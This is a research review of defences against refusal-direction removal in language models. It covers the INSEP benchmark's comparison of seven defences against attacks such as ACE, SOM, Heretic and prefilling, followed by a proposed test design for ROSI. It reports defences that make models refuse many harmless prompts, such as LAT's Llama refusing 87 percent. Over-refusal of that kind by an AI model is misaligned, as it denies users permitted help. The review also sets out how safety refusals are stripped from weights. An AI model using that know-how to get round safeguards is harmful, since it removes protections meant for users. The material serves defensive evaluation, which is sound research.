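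Brugere and colleagues compared a phrase search with a language-model judge on 500 harmful prompts, using versions of Llama 3.2 1B protected by INSEP and by ART, and read every reply on which the two disagreed. In the INSEP model, the judge labelled 37 harmful replies as refusals, including one with instructions for stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations. In the ART model, the phrase search counted 163 evasive replies as compliance. Those evasions did protect the model, because none led to a harmful answer when the researchers asked again. A careful test therefore needs people to read at least a sample of the replies.

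### The INSEP benchmark

Brugere and colleagues at J.P. Morgan compared seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. INSEP, ReFAT, ART and AMRA are designed specifically to resist direction removal. Circuit Breakers and LAT strengthen safety more broadly, and Booster is meant to protect against harmful fine-tuning.

They used five attacks, four of which are forms of direction removal:

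- ordinary removal of the difference in means
- affine concept editing (ACE), which removes the direction and adds a constant offset
- SOM, which removes several directions
- Heretic, the automated tool
- prefilling, which leaves the weights unchanged.

Each defence was trained three times on each model. For ordinary removal, ACE and SOM, the attacker's prompts were also drawn three times, which gave nine results per attack. Heretic and prefilling gave three each, for a total of 33 harm measurements per defence and model. The StrongREJECT classifier scored the replies to prompts from CatQA, the collection that Abu Shairah and colleagues used for ROSI.

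The next table gives averages over the eight models, except for AMRA, which is averaged over seven because it did not fit Phi-4's design. The last column gives the lowest value of coherence, directness or 1 − over-refusal on any model.

| Defence | Mean harm | Composite, average attack | Composite, strongest attack | Lowest quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.783 |
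| Circuit Breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.621 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.671 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.132 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.103 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.897 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.928 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.170 |

INSEP has the lowest harm score and ranks first on both composites. AMRA has the second-lowest harm score but the worst average composite, because it damaged several models. ReFAT preserved reply quality but left the models more harmful after the attacks than unprotected models.

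How the defenses rank depends on the attack. If ACE were the only attack, LAT would rank first with a harm score of 0.043, ahead of INSEP at 0.104. Under Heretic, however, LAT scored 0.506 and INSEP 0.081. Heretic was also the strongest attack on every unprotected model, with an average harm score of 0.820, compared with 0.455 for ordinary removal.

Results for individual models vary widely, as the composites for the average attack show.

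| Model | INSEP | Circuit Breakers | ART | LAT | Booster | ReFAT | AMRA | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.602 | 0.087 | 0.483 | 0.436 | 0.557 | 0.376 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.837 | 0.512 | 0.608 | 0.620 | 0.394 | 0.426 | 0.369 | 0.512 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.850 | 0.648 | 0.667 | 0.473 | 0.699 | 0.512 | 0.083 | 0.660 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.629 | 0.583 | 0.614 | 0.486 | 0.039 | 0.373 | 0.421 | 0.251 |
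| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.865 | 0.459 | 0.607 | 0.533 | 0.552 | 0.292 | 0.419 | 0.470 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.814 | 0.539 | 0.452 | 0.710 | 0.634 | 0.379 | 0.230 | 0.527 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.734 | 0.669 | 0.527 | 0.662 | 0.504 | 0.293 | – | 0.618 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.831 | 0.326 | 0.370 | 0.564 | 0.485 | 0.417 | 0.567 | 0.339 |

Every defence except INSEP did worse than no defence on at least two models. Some of the lowest harm scores come from models that the defence had badly damaged. LAT reduced the harm score to 0.003 in Llama 3.2 1B, but that model refused 87 percent of harmless prompts. With AMRA, only 17 percent of Gemma 2 2B's replies addressed the question. With Booster, only 10 percent of Mistral 7B's replies were coherent.

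INSEP did worst on Mistral 7B, where its average harm score was 0.29 and ART came close to matching it. Under the strongest attack, Circuit Breakers scored slightly higher than INSEP on Mistral (0.581 versus 0.559), although only 62 percent of its replies were coherent. INSEP also raised over-refusal in Phi-4 from about 10 to 22 percent.

### How far to trust the ranking

INSEP, Brugere and colleagues' method, ranks first in their benchmark, but several of their choices favoured it. They selected its training prompts partly by testing combinations on Llama 3.2 1B against their set of attacks. The attackers' prompts also came largely from the same public collections as INSEP's training data. Of the methods compared, only INSEP and ART train against prefilling. Leaving prefilling out hardly changes the averages, though, with INSEP at 0.789 and ART next at 0.540.

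The competing methods mostly used their published settings, which may not suit other models. When Brugere and colleagues searched for better settings on Qwen2.5 7B, the composite score rose from 0.46 to 0.76 for Circuit Breakers, from 0.42 to 0.74 for AMRA and from 0.61 to 0.73 for ART. INSEP still led, even at its default settings, but by much less than in the main comparison.

ReFAT's poor results call for particular caution because the version tested may have been faulty or badly tuned. Brugere and colleagues rebuilt ReFAT from its paper, and in their tests it raised average harm after ordinary removal from 0.455 to 0.643. By contrast, Muhamed and colleagues found that ReFAT reduced the success rate of removal from 90.7 to 8.4 percent in Qwen3 8B and from 66.5 to 7.4 percent in Gemma 2 9B.

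The benchmark doesn't include an attacker who repeatedly measures and removes new directions, although this attack did a lot of damage in Muhamed and colleagues' tests. It also excludes harmful fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues justify this by saying that fine-tuning hardly distinguishes the defences, since 100 steps brought the harm scores of all seven to within 0.07 of the unprotected Llama 3.2 1B's. But the scores were close because none of the defences worked, with INSEP scoring 0.717 and the unprotected model 0.727. If fine-tuning counted as the strongest attack, INSEP's composite score on this model would fall from 0.78 to about 0.26, the same as with no defence.

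### Earlier evaluations

Brugere and colleagues also surveyed how other teams tested their defences. The table covers the five defences designed against direction removal, with INSEP for comparison.

| Defence | Removal attacks | Competing defences | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended refusals | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| ReFAT | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepRefusal | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| ART | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| AMRA | 1 | 4 | 2 |
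| INSEP | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Only the extended-refusal study measured coherence, and none measured directness. The count of attacks slightly understates DeepRefusal's testing, because Xie and colleagues tried both the original model's direction and a new one. Most papers that introduce attacks test them only on unprotected models. The published results therefore overlap too little to rank the defences reliably.

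Muhamed and colleagues' evaluation, which appeared too late for the survey, fills part of the gap. They compared DDO with six trained defences on Llama 3 8B, tested them against ordinary removal, repeated removal and Heretic, and averaged the scores from three harm judges. They also measured conversation quality after the attack, whereas the INSEP benchmark's quality scores appear to have been measured before it. After eight rounds of removal, ReFAT scored 4.01 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.82 for DDO and 6.17 for RepBend, so part of ReFAT's apparent resistance came from damaged replies.

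### A test for ROSI

Neither evaluation includes ROSI. ROSI's harm refusal rates come from Llama Guard 3 alone, without a measure of coherence or directness. Algebraically, removing the exact direction should cancel the injection, but a real attacker works from an estimate of that direction, so it would still take an experiment to learn how much of the injection an attack removes.

Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B are good models to start with because they appear in both the ROSI experiments and the INSEP benchmark. Yi 6B would be a useful addition, since ROSI raised its refusal rate the most among the nine aligned models. Each model needs several versions:

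- the unedited model
- ROSI at two or more strengths
- ROSI's formula with a random vector in place of the refusal direction
- INSEP alone, and INSEP with ROSI added.

The testers should attack every version with the benchmark's five methods and with repeated removal, using prompts that played no part in the defence. As a check on the experiment, they should also remove the exact vector that ROSI injected, because the edited and unedited models should then have identical weights, apart from rounding. ROSI has no training run to repeat, so the testers could draw its 50 prompt pairs three times and test each draw against each of three samples of the attacker's prompts.

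Before the attack, researchers should measure MMLU accuracy and over-refusal, including on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After the attack, they should measure how harmful, coherent and direct the replies are, and have people read some of the replies that the judge labels safe.

The main test compares the harm scores of the ROSI model and the unedited model, each after the strongest attack that leaves its replies coherent. Equal scores would mean that ROSI adds no protection against removal. A lower score for ROSI, with equally coherent and direct replies, would mean that some of the added refusal survives. ROSI could also score higher, because it may make the direction easier to estimate. With 550 prompts and about half the replies harmful, the difference between two independent rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25 / 550), or about 3 percentage points. A gap of less than about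 6 points could be chance, although comparing the replies prompt by prompt would make the test more sensitive.
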